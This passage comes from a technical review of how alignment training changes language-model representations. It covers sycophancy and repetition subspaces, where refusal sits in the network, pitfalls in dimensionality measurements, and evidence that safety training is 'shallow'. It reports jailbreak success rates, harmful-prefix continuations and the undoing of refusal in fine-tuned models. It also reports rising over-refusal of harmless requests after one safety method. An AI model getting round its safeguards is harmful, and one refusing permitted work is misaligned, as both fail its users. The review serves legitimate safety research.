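Wang and colleagues tested whether the repetition subspace affects behaviour by weakening or strengthening the activations inside it while the models generated text. Repetition was more common at the strongest setting than at the weakest in all 23 models, by 12 percentage points on average. The sycophancy subspaces of different models were partly alike. After the best linear alignment, the average correlation between two models' coordinates was 0.52, compared with 0.22 for the same number of random neurons. For ten pairs of base and instruct models it was 0.75, but a linear alignment cancels out any rotation, so instruction tuning could have rotated the subspace without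 changing this figure.

### Moving a subspace or using it differently

To separate the ways that training can change a behaviour, Wang and colleagues use an approximate formula for its probability:

p(behaviour) ≈ σ( β · z + τ ), where z = Uᵀφ

Here φ holds the standardised activations of the selected neurons, and the columns of U span the subspace. The vector z is the response's position within the subspace, β describes how strongly each coordinate affects the behaviour, and τ is the threshold. If training changes U, the subspace moves, which they call rewriting. If U stays the same but the typical positions z, the weights β or the threshold τ change, the model uses the same subspace differently, which they call reweighting.

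They measure movement with principal angles. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If U_a and U_b have r perpendicular unit columns each, the singular values of U_aᵀU_b are the cosines of these angles. The overlap is the average of the squared cosines:

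S = (1/r) ‖U_aᵀU_b‖² = (1/r) Σ cos² θ_i

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Identical subspaces have an overlap of 1, and perpendicular ones have an overlap of 0. Two planes that meet at 60° in three-dimensional space share a line, so their principal angles are 0° and 60° and their overlap is (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625. Even unrelated subspaces overlap somewhat. Two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an average overlap of r/d.

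Wang and colleagues then trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to show each behaviour either more ("up") or less ("down"). They used SFT on desired examples, DPO on pairs of desired and undesired examples, or SFT followed by DPO. The separation figure in the table measures how well the base model's subspace still distinguishes responses with the behaviour from those without it, relative to the trained model's own subspace.

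| Behaviour and training | Overlap with base model (up / down) | Average angle (up / down) | Separation retained (up / down) | Probability of the behaviour (up / down) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, SFT | 0.69 / 0.71 | 28° / 26° | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.92 |
| Repetition, DPO | 0.96 / 0.92 | 4° / 7° | 1.10 / 1.05 | 0.92 / 0.88 |
| Repetition, SFT then DPO | 0.60 / 0.60 | 36° / 35° | 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.97 / 0.60 |
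| Sycophancy, SFT | 0.77 / 0.80 | 25° / 22° | 0.97 / 0.81 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
| Sycophancy, DPO | 0.94 / 0.94 | 10° / 10° | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.34 |
| Sycophancy, SFT then DPO | 0.72 / 0.70 | 29° / 31° | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.39 |

The average overlap with the base model was 0.75 after SFT and 0.94 after DPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite a behaviour's geometry, while reward-based training mostly reweights it.

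### Problems with the comparison

The difference may come from the amount of training rather than the method. SFT used a learning rate 20 times higher than DPO did and ran for 100 to 600 steps, compared with 60 for DPO. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far the weights can move, and this limit was 33 to 200 times higher for SFT.

DPO also barely changed the behaviours. After SFT, the probability of a sycophantic response was 44 percentage points higher in the "up" model than in the "down" model, but after DPO the gap was 3 points. The DPO model trained to repeat itself produced slightly less repeated text than the one trained not to, with repetition rates of 0.40 and 0.43. A training run that hardly changes a behaviour would probably leave the behaviour's subspace in place, whatever the objective.

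Intermediate checkpoints support the same conclusion. After six steps, the two DPO runs on sycophancy had the same overlap (0.9498), average angle and probability of sycophancy, although they were training in opposite directions. Unless the identical values are a copying error, neither run had noticeably changed the model yet, and the overlap was 0.05 short of 1 because of the measurement itself. The next 54 steps lowered the overlap by only about 0.01.

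The repetition figures may mostly reflect how many of the classifier's selected neurons changed. The reported distances between subspaces imply that the DPO comparisons used 25 dimensions. An overlap of 0.96 and an average angle of 3.6° are then exactly what we would see if 24 directions matched and one were perpendicular, and 0.92 and 7.2° fit two perpendicular directions. This would happen if the classifier selected one or two different neurons after training, even if the new neurons carried almost the same information as the old ones. The sycophancy figures don't fit this pattern, so they are better evidence of a real rotation.

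Selecting eigenvectors by variance also has the same problem as effective rank. In the base Llama 3.1 8B, the leading axis of the sycophancy subspace held 43% of the variance, but its cosine similarity with the classifier's direction was only 0.003. The similarity was 0.18 with contributions instead of activations. Much of the measured movement could therefore involve variation among the selected neurons that has little to do with sycophancy.

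After SFT, the old subspace still retained 81% to 97% of the separation, which suggests that "rewriting" is too strong a word for SFT's effect. DPO sometimes changed the geometry too. When it followed SFT, the overlap with the base model fell by a further 0.05 to 0.11.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for a stable subspace is more direct than their evidence for reweighting, since changes in position and sensitivity under DPO were usually modest. They write about reward optimisation in general, but their controlled runs tested only DPO, on one model with one random seed. A fairer test would continue DPO until it changed sycophancy as much as SFT did, and estimate the base model's subspace twice from different responses to see how much the overlap varies by chance. Including RLHF would also help.

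### How training affects the concentration of refusal

A behaviour can also be concentrated in a few parts of the network. This is separate from how many directions it occupies, since one attention head can write in many directions and many heads can write in the same one. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites earlier findings that 50 attention heads are responsible for safety behaviour in Llama models, and that 5% of neurons can account for over 90% of the causal effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, though, 5% would still be about 23,000 feed-forward neurons.

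Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the training method affects this concentration. They trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B) to refuse harmful requests in three ways:

- ordinary SFT
- SFT on examples that reason about whether a request is safe before answering
- ORPO, a preference method that, unlike DPO, needs no reference model

They then compared hidden states on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from reasoning-based SFT. In Llama and Qwen, the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts differed most in the middle-to-late layers after SFT and ORPO, but after reasoning-based SFT the difference grew gradually through the network.

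Nguyen and colleagues describe this gradual growth as a more distributed form of refusal. They also tested causal effects with activation patching, copying activations from one prompt's run into another's and measuring the change in refusal. After ordinary SFT, the component of Llama with the largest effect was a single attention head, which worked against refusal (normalised effect −0.33). After reasoning-based SFT, it was one feed-forward block near the end (+0.90). So the signal was spread over more layers, but its causal effect may have become more concentrated. ORPO spread the effect over several feed-forward blocks.

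The other models showed different patterns. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO both gave fairly even effects across the tested components, from 0.24 to 0.47, while reasoning-based SFT made them uneven. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks dominated after all three kinds of training. The effect of a training method on concentration therefore depends heavily on the base model.

Spreading refusal over more components didn't reliably make it more robust. Jailbreak prompts, written to get around refusal, succeeded 44% of the time on Gemma after SFT but only 3% of the time after ORPO, although refusal was spread similarly evenly across components in both cases. The preference data may explain some of this gap. ORPO used about 11,000 prompts with paired responses, while the SFT methods used about 20,000 prompts with one response each, though Nguyen and colleagues describe the training data as matched.

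Some of the measurements are also noisy. Between two runs of the same Gemma ORPO checkpoint, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts for that checkpoint, the new ranking of its components correlated at only 0.39 with the original. A low correlation isn't surprising if the components have nearly equal effects, but it makes individual rankings unreliable.

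Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method they tested achieved three goals at once: spreading refusal over many components, strengthening it without losing general ability, and allowing corrections through small local edits. The first and third goals partly conflict by definition, because the more components share a behaviour, the less an edit to one of them can change it.

### From few directions to "shallow"

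Safety training could have done more than add a switch even if one direction controls refusal, because almost any yes-or-no decision ends in a single number. A network that detects tumours in scans may produce one score per scan, but computing that score can involve every layer. At a language model's last layer, there is always a direction that controls the choice between "Sorry" and "Sure", which is the difference between their two output vectors. Arditi and colleagues' finding is more informative because the direction affected whole responses. It identifies the signal that controls refusal but doesn't explain how the model computes when that signal should be strong.

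That computation could be extensive, because a model that refuses the right requests has to distinguish a question about poisoning a neighbour from one about treating a poisoned child, across many languages and phrasings. Nguyen and colleagues' steering experiments suggest that recognising harm and carrying out a refusal happen at least partly in different layers. In Gemma after reasoning-based SFT, pushing hidden states towards refusal in layers 22 to 26, where harmful and harmless prompts differed most, cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts by 18.8 percentage points. The same push in mostly later layers, where patching had the largest effect on refusal, cut it by only 5.8 points. In Qwen after SFT, the reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points. Steering the earlier set probably had more effect because later layers process the signal further, although it could also have disturbed the model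 more. Qwen's general knowledge scores collapsed when the earlier set was steered, while Gemma's stayed stable.

However, a rich computation upstream doesn't mean the alignment training is deep, because pretraining may have produced most of that computation. Nguyen and colleagues note that copying activations in the first layer already affected refusal in nearly all of their trained models, and take this as a sign that concepts of harm come from pretraining. This evidence is weak because hidden states in the first layer are still close to the words of the prompt, so copying them may do little more than swap the prompts.

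Abu Shairah and colleagues report restoring refusal in the Dolphin models, which developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety, by strengthening a direction already present in those models. The models therefore still represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests, even though fine-tuning had removed its effect on their behaviour. But any competent language model probably distinguishes bomb-making from baking, so this doesn't show that finer judgements about harm survived too.

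A trained behaviour can be called "shallow" because it depends on few directions, is easily reversed, involves a small weight change, or affects few tokens. Evidence of few directions directly supports only the first sense. It gives limited support to the second, because someone with access to the weights can alter a simple signal with little effort, but it doesn't show that further training on ordinary data would remove the behaviour. The other two senses need separate evidence. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces the concentration of safety training in the first response tokens to the base model's existing ability to continue a refusal once it has begun, which doesn't depend on how many directions carry the decision to refuse.

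Researchers could test how much of the computation upstream of refusal comes from alignment training by joining the early layers of a base model to the later layers of its aligned version. If the combined model refused the same requests as the aligned one, including borderline ones, pretraining would have supplied most of the recognition of harm. If it refused equally often but refused different requests, alignment training would have changed the recognition as well as the response, even if one direction still controlled refusal in both models.

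## How far the measurements can be trusted

Researchers can test a refusal direction by removing it and checking what the model writes, but they have no equally direct test for the dimensionality of a whole cloud of hidden states. Conclusions about dimensionality depend on the estimator measuring what it is supposed to measure and on the comparison between checkpoints being fair. The first requirement is more basic, and there is a proof that estimators of intrinsic dimension can't always meet it.

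### Why a layer can't add dimensions

Schulte and Rügamer prove that in most kinds of neural network, the true intrinsic dimension can't rise from one layer to the next. But the estimated dimension usually rises in the early layers of both image and language models. They conclude that the estimates don't track the true dimension, even as a relative measure.

Their proof uses the pointwise dimension. Let μ(B(x, r)) be the probability that a random hidden state lies within a distance r of a point x. Then

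d(x) = lim_{r→0} ln μ(B(x, r)) / ln r

On a flat sheet, this probability grows as r², so the ratio tends to 2.

A map f is Lipschitz if some constant L exists such that f never multiplies the distance between two points by more than L. Every point within r/L of x then lands within r of f(x). If ν gives the probabilities after the map,

ν(B(f(x), r)) ≥ μ(B(x, r/L))

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln r reverses the inequality, because ln r is negative for small r. As r shrinks, ln(r/L)/ln r tends to 1, so the constant L doesn't affect the limit. The dimension at f(x) is therefore at most the dimension at x. It can be lower, as when the map flattens a sheet into a line.

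Matrix multiplications, normalisation layers and the usual activation functions are all Lipschitz. Standard attention is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded, which is a mild condition for a trained model. The result also holds if the data lie on several separate surfaces.

### What the estimates respond to

The estimators also have a large bias in high dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 random points from balls of known dimension and applied TwoNN and MLE. Both estimates were too low, and the error grew with the dimension. One likely reason is that most of a high-dimensional ball's volume is near its surface. In 50 dimensions, 99.5% of the volume lies in the outermost tenth of the radius, so most points have neighbours mainly on one side. Noise has the opposite effect. Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN's estimates were much too high on noisy simulated data with a known local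 dimension.

To find out why the estimates rise across layers, Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia-6.9B. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brings their ratio closer to 1. For example, if a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 10 and 11, TwoNN's formula gives a dimension of about 10. Adding 10 to both distances raises the estimate to about 20.

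They link this growth to hidden states getting longer from layer to layer. But length can't be the whole explanation, because doubling every hidden state doubles all the distances and leaves their ratios the same, so the expansion has to be uneven. This fits their finding that the estimates rise and fall across layers with the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which is the logarithm of effective rank. They suggest reading the estimates as a sign of how evenly variance spreads over linear directions.

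That reading may be right across layers but seems to fail across checkpoints. In Pythia models, the effective rank that Li and colleagues measured fell late in training, while the intrinsic dimension that Cheng and colleagues measured was highest at the end. The two studies used different texts, which might explain the conflict.

### Where the theorem applies

The theorem doesn't directly cover the last token's hidden state, which most language-model studies use. It assumes that each layer's representation is a function of the previous layer's. This is true of an image network, and of all the hidden states in a prompt taken together, but the last token's state also depends on the states of earlier tokens, through attention. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, each described by one independent number. Before attention, the last token's state contains only its own number, so the cloud of last-token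 states across prompts has dimension 1. After attention, the state can contain both numbers, which raises the dimension to 2. This is consistent with the theorem, because the states of the two tokens taken together already had dimension 2 before attention.

Schulte and Rügamer's second result does cover last-token states. A vocabulary is finite, so the possible prompts of finite length can be listed, and so can the hidden states they produce. Any set that can be listed this way has dimension zero. If a hidden state has probability c, a ball of radius r around it contains at least that much probability however small r is, so ln c / ln r tends to zero as r shrinks. The true dimension is therefore zero in every layer of every language model, and a rise in the estimates cannot be a rise in true dimension.

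But this result makes the true dimension useless for describing a language model. The true dimension concerns distances far smaller than those between any hidden states a researcher will collect, whereas an estimator describes the cloud at the distances between sampled points. A strip 1 unit long and 0.001 wide has dimension 2. With 100 random points on it, neighbours are typically about 0.01 apart, so the strip looks like a line and TwoNN gives a value near 1. If a layer stretches the strip's width a thousandfold, the points fill a square and the estimate rises to about 2. The true dimension hasn't changed, but the layer has enlarged a faint distinction, which might make it easier for later layers to use. Cheng and colleagues' classifiers did best at several language tasks in the layers where the estimates peaked, so the peak may well be informative even though "intrinsic dimension" is the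 wrong name for it.

The theorem also compares layers within one network, while studies of fine-tuning compare checkpoints. A base model and its tuned version process the same text separately, and the tuned model's hidden states are not generally a function of the base model's. If the base model doesn't represent some property of the text and the tuned model does, the dimension can rise. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a real change between checkpoints, but the biases still affect how large the change appears.

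### The effect of the last word

Nouns appeared to have a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions until Osman and colleagues matched the two groups for vocabulary, which reversed the order. Their original 10,000 noun passages ended in more than 2,600 different words, or about four passages per word, while the preposition passages ended in only about 43, or over 230 passages per word. They estimated dimension with GRIDE, using the distances to the 64th and 128th nearest neighbours. Hidden states for the same final word tend to cluster, so a preposition's 128 nearest neighbours could all be the same preposition, while most of a noun's neighbours had to be other nouns. The first comparison therefore measured how a single word varies across contexts for prepositions, but how words differ from each other for nouns. In the matched comparison, both groups had 25 words with 400 passages each.

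The switch between these two kinds of measurement has a simple formula. If N passages end in n different words, each word has N/n passages. The k-th neighbour can no longer share the word once N/n falls to k, which happens at

n = N/k

With N = 10,000 and k = 100, the switch begins at 100 words. GRIDE also uses the neighbour at k/2, so it isn't complete until 200 words:

| Different final words | Passages per word | 50th neighbour | 100th neighbour |
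|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | Can be the same word | Can be the same word |
| 100 | 100 | Can be the same word | Must be a different word |
| 200 | 50 | Must be a different word | Must be a different word |

Osman and colleagues tested the formula on 11 datasets, with 1 to 10,000 different nouns, at six neighbourhood sizes. In all eight models, the switch came where the formula predicts. Datasets with fewer nouns had higher estimates below the switch and lower estimates above it.

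The clusters are looser in the last layers. In the most varied datasets, only 20% to 40% of the neighbours that could have shared a word did so in these layers, compared with nearly all in earlier layers. Right at the switch, this loosening produced a sharp second peak in the late layers, which Osman and colleagues consider an artefact. Some late peaks in other studies could have the same cause.

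This is a serious problem when comparing a base model and a tuned model on their own outputs. Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 responses from each model, cuts each response off at a random point and measures the last hidden state. If the truncated responses end in 500 different words for the base model and 50 for the tuned model, the two estimates at k = 100 describe different things. Such a gap is plausible because preference training tends to make a model's answers less varied.

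Matching the final words wouldn't remove the whole effect, because style also affects the measured dimension. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) measured the dimension of the token vectors within single texts. Scientific and technical writing averaged about 7.5 to 8, while essays, forum posts and fiction averaged about 9 to 10.5. Texts with a more varied vocabulary also had higher dimensions. A tuned model that writes in a more formal, repetitive style could therefore have a lower measured dimension on its own outputs, even if it represented any given text exactly as the base model did.

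Running both models on both sets of responses separates the effect of the text from the effect of the model. Li and colleagues avoided mixing the two effects by measuring every checkpoint on the same web passages. Huang and colleagues found a rise in effective rank on a model's own mathematics solutions, so their result is more open to doubt.

### Outliers

Effective rank doesn't use neighbours, so it avoids these problems, but a few extreme values can distort it. Language models often produce hidden states with one or a few coordinates hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, usually at the first token of a prompt. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows why this lowers the measured dimensionality. Let M be the squared length of the first token's hidden state and R the total squared length of all the others. If the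 hidden states aren't centred, the top direction must account for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. In a 100-token prompt whose first vector is 100 times longer than each of the others, that share is 99%.

In Llama 3 8B, deleting what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token kept the entropy of the spectrum in later layers at 0.4 to 0.5 bits, instead of letting it drop to 0.02. So most of the apparent compression in those layers came from a single token's long vector. In two Pythia models, such vectors appeared around step 1,000 of pretraining, so measurements across all the tokens of a document could partly reflect their arrival.

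Wang measured the effect on an unmodified Qwen3-0.6B, using every token of 256 texts. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length changed the result enormously in a middle layer and hardly at all in the last:

| Layer | Rescaled | Share of variance in top direction | Effective rank | Singular-value version, uncentred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 28 | No | 99.5% | 1.06 | 120 |
| 14 of 28 | Yes | 5.8% | 309 | 718 |
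| Last | No | 13.4% | 193 | 771 |
| Last | Yes | 13.1% | 192 | 765 |

The minimum effective rank is 1, so a value of 1.06 can hardly fall, and a real contraction of the other directions would not show up in the measurement. A slight weakening of the outlier direction could also raise the effective rank and look like an expansion.

Measuring only last tokens leaves out the first token, which is the main source of the problem. Some of the problem may remain, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that punctuation and special tokens can have extreme values too. For example, suppose a cloud of vectors with a typical length of 10 varies equally in 100 directions. If 1% of the texts end in a token whose vector has a length of 1,000 and always points the same way, the effective rank drops from about 100 to 1.1. If only 0.1% of the texts do, it still drops to about 2.

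### The final normalisation

The last layer escapes the distortion in Wang's table because the model has already rescaled its vectors. In many current models, a normalisation step comes between the last layer and the output vectors. It replaces each coordinate h_i with

g_i h_i / √( (1/d) Σ h_j² )

where the gains g_i are learned weights. The division makes the vectors similar in length, and the gains then stretch some coordinates and shrink others, so both parts can change the effective rank.

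"The last layer" can therefore mean the vectors before or after normalisation. Wang notes that the last set of hidden states that a widely used software library returns for Qwen3 has been normalised, while the states for all other layers have not. Schulte and Rügamer left the last layer out of most of their plots because normalisation altered it so drastically, making the vectors much longer in Llama and Mistral and much shorter in Pythia. A jump at the end of a layer-by-layer plot may be due only to normalisation.

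The gains matter to a comparison between checkpoints only if training changes them. Mukherjee and colleagues found that preference training and reinforcement learning barely changed them, so the gains probably explain little of the difference between checkpoints at those stages.

Even after normalisation, the model doesn't use all directions equally. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how language models represent words, compares shares of variance in the final hidden states before and after multiplying them by the output vectors, on the same tokens. Differences between parts of speech made up a larger share after the multiplication. Researchers could likewise calculate effective rank from the scores for each token, after subtracting each text's average score. The result would exclude variation that can't affect the next token, and it wouldn't change if training doubled a coordinate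 of the hidden states and halved the matching entries in the output vectors.

### Centring, sample size and chat templates

In Wang's runs with too high a learning rate, centring sometimes reversed the direction of the change. It mattered less in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which compares the variety of model outputs under different prompts, using the effective rank and participation ratio of text embeddings. Every alternative phrasing scored higher than the baseline with and without centring, although the uncentred values were smaller because the average vector dominated them. Calculating both versions takes very little computation and shows whether a result depends on centring.

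The effect of sample size is easier to predict. For a participation ratio γ and P texts, Chun and colleagues derive an approximation that, when a researcher can observe every coordinate, becomes

1/measured ≈ 1/γ + 1/P

Suppose fine-tuning doubles the true participation ratio from 50 to 100. With 1,000 texts, the measured values are about 48 and 91, which is close to a doubling. With 100 texts, they are about 33 and 50, an increase of only about 50%. Small samples therefore tend to hide changes, and using more texts for one checkpoint than for the other can create false ones.

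Estimates of dimensionality often keep their order even when their values are inaccurate. In Chun and colleagues' test on Llama 3, the uncorrected estimate was far too low with about 48 sentences per language, but it kept the overall shape across layers. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) ranked eight models by effective rank and participation ratio and found that the rankings were broadly stable across sample sizes and datasets. But differences between model families are probably larger than those between two checkpoints of one model, so the stable rankings are only weak evidence that comparisons before and after fine-tuning are reliable.

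Chat templates may be the hardest choice to get right, and few studies, if any, appear to have measured their effect on dimensionality. A template ends every prompt with the same marker, which opens the assistant's turn. By Osman and colleagues' formula, 10,000 such prompts share one final token, so an intrinsic dimension estimate describes only how that token's representation varies between contexts. Web passages cut off at 512 tokens end in many different words, and the same estimator would mostly compare those words.

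Using a chat template can bias a comparison between a base model and a tuned model, and so can omitting it. The template contains special tokens that the base model may never have seen in training, but without it the tuned model receives the conversation in an unfamiliar form. Researchers can separate these effects by running each model both ways. If the tuned model has a lower effective rank than the base model only when the template is present, training may have changed how the model responds to the template and left its representations of other text mostly unchanged.

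### Variance and usefulness

An accurate measurement of dimensionality may still reveal little about what a model can do. Pythia-1B's accuracy on SciQ fell to about chance with only its ten highest-variance directions and hardly changed without them. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in five other base models, and with 50 directions as well as ten:

| Model | All directions | Only top 10 | Only top 50 | Without top 10 | Without top 50 |
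|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 22.5% | 31.8% | 84.9% | 83.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 86.6% | 23.2% | 32.4% | 85.5% | 85.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 88.4% | 21.9% | 31.7% | 88.0% | 87.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 20.2% | 32.7% | 89.3% | 90.6% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 95.3% | 19.9% | 32.6% | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 97.0% | 15.5% | 30.8% | 96.6% | 97.0% |

Removing the top 50 directions never changed accuracy by more than 1.1 points. Keeping only those 50 left the models slightly better than chance.

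These results are a problem for effective rank, which depends heavily on the directions that weren't needed for SciQ. In a spectrum of 1,000 directions that follows a power law with α = 1, the top ten hold 39% of the variance, and removing them raises the effective rank from about 180 to about 470. If a real model had this spectrum, removing those ten directions would look like a large expansion, even though it barely changed the model's SciQ score.

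The experiment doesn't show that the top directions are useless. A multiple-choice test depends only on differences between the scores of four answers, so a direction that raises all four equally has no effect on the result. It might still matter when the model writes freely, for instance by making common words more likely than rare ones. It's also possible that any small set of directions would fail, because the model has to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens. Testing the model with 10 or 50 random directions would help check this.

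Chakraborty and colleagues' comparison of eight models also suggests that dimensionality is a poor guide to ability. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B scored similarly on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but Qwen-3B had a much lower effective rank and participation ratio. Across all eight models, both measures correlated negatively with scores on three benchmarks, but none of the correlations was statistically significant.

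A rise in effective rank doesn't by itself show whether a model has learned a skill or suffered damage. Besides the run that overfitted to eight examples, Wang trained Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics at eight times the usual learning rate. The model got better at mathematics and worse at general instructions. The singular-value version of effective rank rose slightly in all three seeds, and it had risen far more in the overfitted model. Wang also found that the loss on held-out text usually revealed damage at least as early as any measure of the spectrum did.

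### One run is one observation

Li and colleagues observed the post-training trend in one lineage, Tülu 3.1, and used several random seeds only in their separate OLMo-2 1B experiment. The steady movement within each Tülu stage makes random measurement error an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether another base model, dataset or learning rate would produce the same directions of change. More checkpoints from the same run wouldn't do much to answer that question. Wang treats each training run as one observation, however many measurements it includes.

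Small differences between seeds can still cause mistakes. After 1,000 steps of normal fine-tuning, Wang's three runs had a mean effective rank of 174.8 with a standard deviation of 1.6. Wang then designed an alarm for damaged training, set its thresholds using two healthy runs and tested it on the third. It gave a false alarm whichever run was held out, because the healthy runs differed from each other by more than each one fluctuated. The near-doubling of effective rank in the overfitted model is far larger than this variation, but a change of 1% or 2% could come from the seed.

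Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational", a caveat that applies more to their explanations of behaviour than to their measurements. Their data are good evidence of how effective rank changed in this Tülu run, but weak evidence that SFT, DPO and RLVR generally have these effects, and weaker still that the changes in effective rank caused the changes in behaviour.

### A checklist for before-and-after comparisons

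A credible comparison of two checkpoints would meet most of these conditions:

1. **Same texts.** Both models read identical texts, including ordinary prose and conversations. If the texts include model outputs, both models read both sets.
2. **Template.** Each model reads the conversations with and without the chat template.
3. **Full definition.** The paper states the formula, layer, token position and centring, and whether the vectors come from before or after the final normalisation.
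4. **Outliers.** The paper gives the top direction's share of the variance and repeats the measurement with all vectors rescaled to the same length.
5. **Sample size.** Both checkpoints use the same number of texts, and the result holds with half as many.
6. **Neighbourhoods.** Any estimate of intrinsic dimension covers several values of k, and the paper reports how many neighbours share a final word.
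7. **Repeated training.** Several runs start from the same checkpoint with different seeds, and each counts as one observation.
8. **Control run.** Another copy of the starting checkpoint trains for the same number of steps on ordinary pretraining text.
9. **Behaviour.** The researchers measure the behaviour they want to explain, and test any causal claim by changing the relevant directions.

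## Behavioural evidence on how deep alignment training goes

The claim that alignment training is shallow rests mostly on tests of what models write. The best-known test measures where in a response an aligned model differs from its base model. In 2024, Qi and colleagues used it to compare Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, both now old models, with the chat versions that Meta and Google trained from them.

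They took 330 harmful instructions from HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, and paired each with a harmful answer from another model. At each position k in the answer, they calculated

D_k = KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) )

where x is the instruction and y_<k is the answer up to that position. Both models read the same text at every step, so D_k measures how differently they would continue it. If the base model gives a refusal word a probability of 1% and the aligned model gives it 99%, D_k is about 4.5. If the two models give a word 50% and 60%, it is about 0.02.

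On average, D_k was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer. The aligned models were very likely to open with a refusal, but once a response contained harmful text, they continued it much as the base models would.

When Qi and colleagues started the base models' responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Both models had already learned during pretraining how to continue a refusal, so most of the effect of safety training could come from making them start one.

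The fall in D_k may not be specific to safety. Longer text constrains what comes next more tightly, so two models that differ only in style should also agree more at later positions. Measuring D_k on harmless answers would show how much of the fall is due to this.

One of the two remedies Qi and colleagues propose is to train models on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This raised the divergence at later positions and often made models more robust. In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied the same training to newer models, including Llama 3 8B, and it again made them much better at recovering from a harmful start.

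The other remedy protects the opening tokens during later fine-tuning, by replacing the usual loss with

−Σ_t (2/β_t) log σ( β_t log( π(y_t) / π_aligned(y_t) ) )

where each probability depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens. At the start of training, each token has the same weight in the gradient as in ordinary SFT. Once a token is ten times more probable than the aligned model made it, its weight falls to about 2% if β_t = 2, but only to 89% if β_t = 0.1. A large β_t for the first few tokens therefore keeps the opening close to that of the aligned model and lets the rest of the response change.

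### Why training changes the first tokens most

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. People who write SFT examples don't write responses that start to help with a crime and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so it gets almost no penalty for handling one badly.

Lyu and colleagues add an explanation based on gradients. They argue that a base model tends to continue a response the way it began, a tendency they call autoregressive consistency. Once a refusal is under way, the base model predicts the rest fairly well, so training has little left to correct. In SFT, the gradient on the score of the correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The gradient is therefore 19 times as large for a token with p = 0.05 as for one with p = 0.95.

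Their theorem also covers DPO. If the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε at every late position, the matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the scores has a squared norm below 2ε. The gradient of the probabilities with respect to the weights then has norm at most C√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the scores depend on the weights.

Real next-token probabilities are lower on average than this proof needs. In Llama-2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but Lyu and colleagues describe values of around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language. At ε = 0.5, the theorem bounds the squared size of that matrix at 1, but the squared size can never exceed 0.25, so the theorem is informative only for probabilities above 0.875. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the data support a softer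 version of their assumption. The explanation is still plausible, because an average of 0.5 can include many tokens to which the model assigns a probability near 1.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the pattern to gradients, but argues that early tokens influence all later predictions while the signal from later tokens weakens over a long context. Lyu and colleagues' account is easier to test because it predicts which late tokens should have small gradients. It also fits the success of recovery training, where the gradient is large at the start of the refusal because the base model doesn't expect a refusal there.

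If models tend to continue whatever they have started, a safe opening isn't enough to keep the whole response safe. Lyu and colleagues found that even after a long refusal, a response could turn harmful once some harmful text had appeared in it. They concluded that models should learn to return to a refusal from any point in a response.

### Spreading the change over an assessment

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that a short span of text sets the course of a response and try to control what that span contains. Their model first assesses what the user wants, then writes a decision to comply or refuse, and then replies. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model for a correct decision. A simple rule can check the decision because the researchers know which training conversations are harmful.

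The trained model and an untrained copy had the same instructions to assess and decide. The KL divergence between them spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and gradually disappeared in the reply.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, original model | 59.9% | 46.1% |
| Safe responses, new instructions only | 66.3% | 71.8% |
| Safe responses, after training | 90.4% | 93.4% |
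| Refusals of harmless requests (XSTest), original model | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| Refusals of harmless requests (XSTest), after training | 20.4% | 26.4% |

The safety scores are averages across five sets of conversations in which a harmful aim emerges over several turns. Both the improvement in safety and the rise in unnecessary refusals are large. Removing the decision from the format reduced safety more than any other change Ma and colleagues tried, and much more than removing the assessment.

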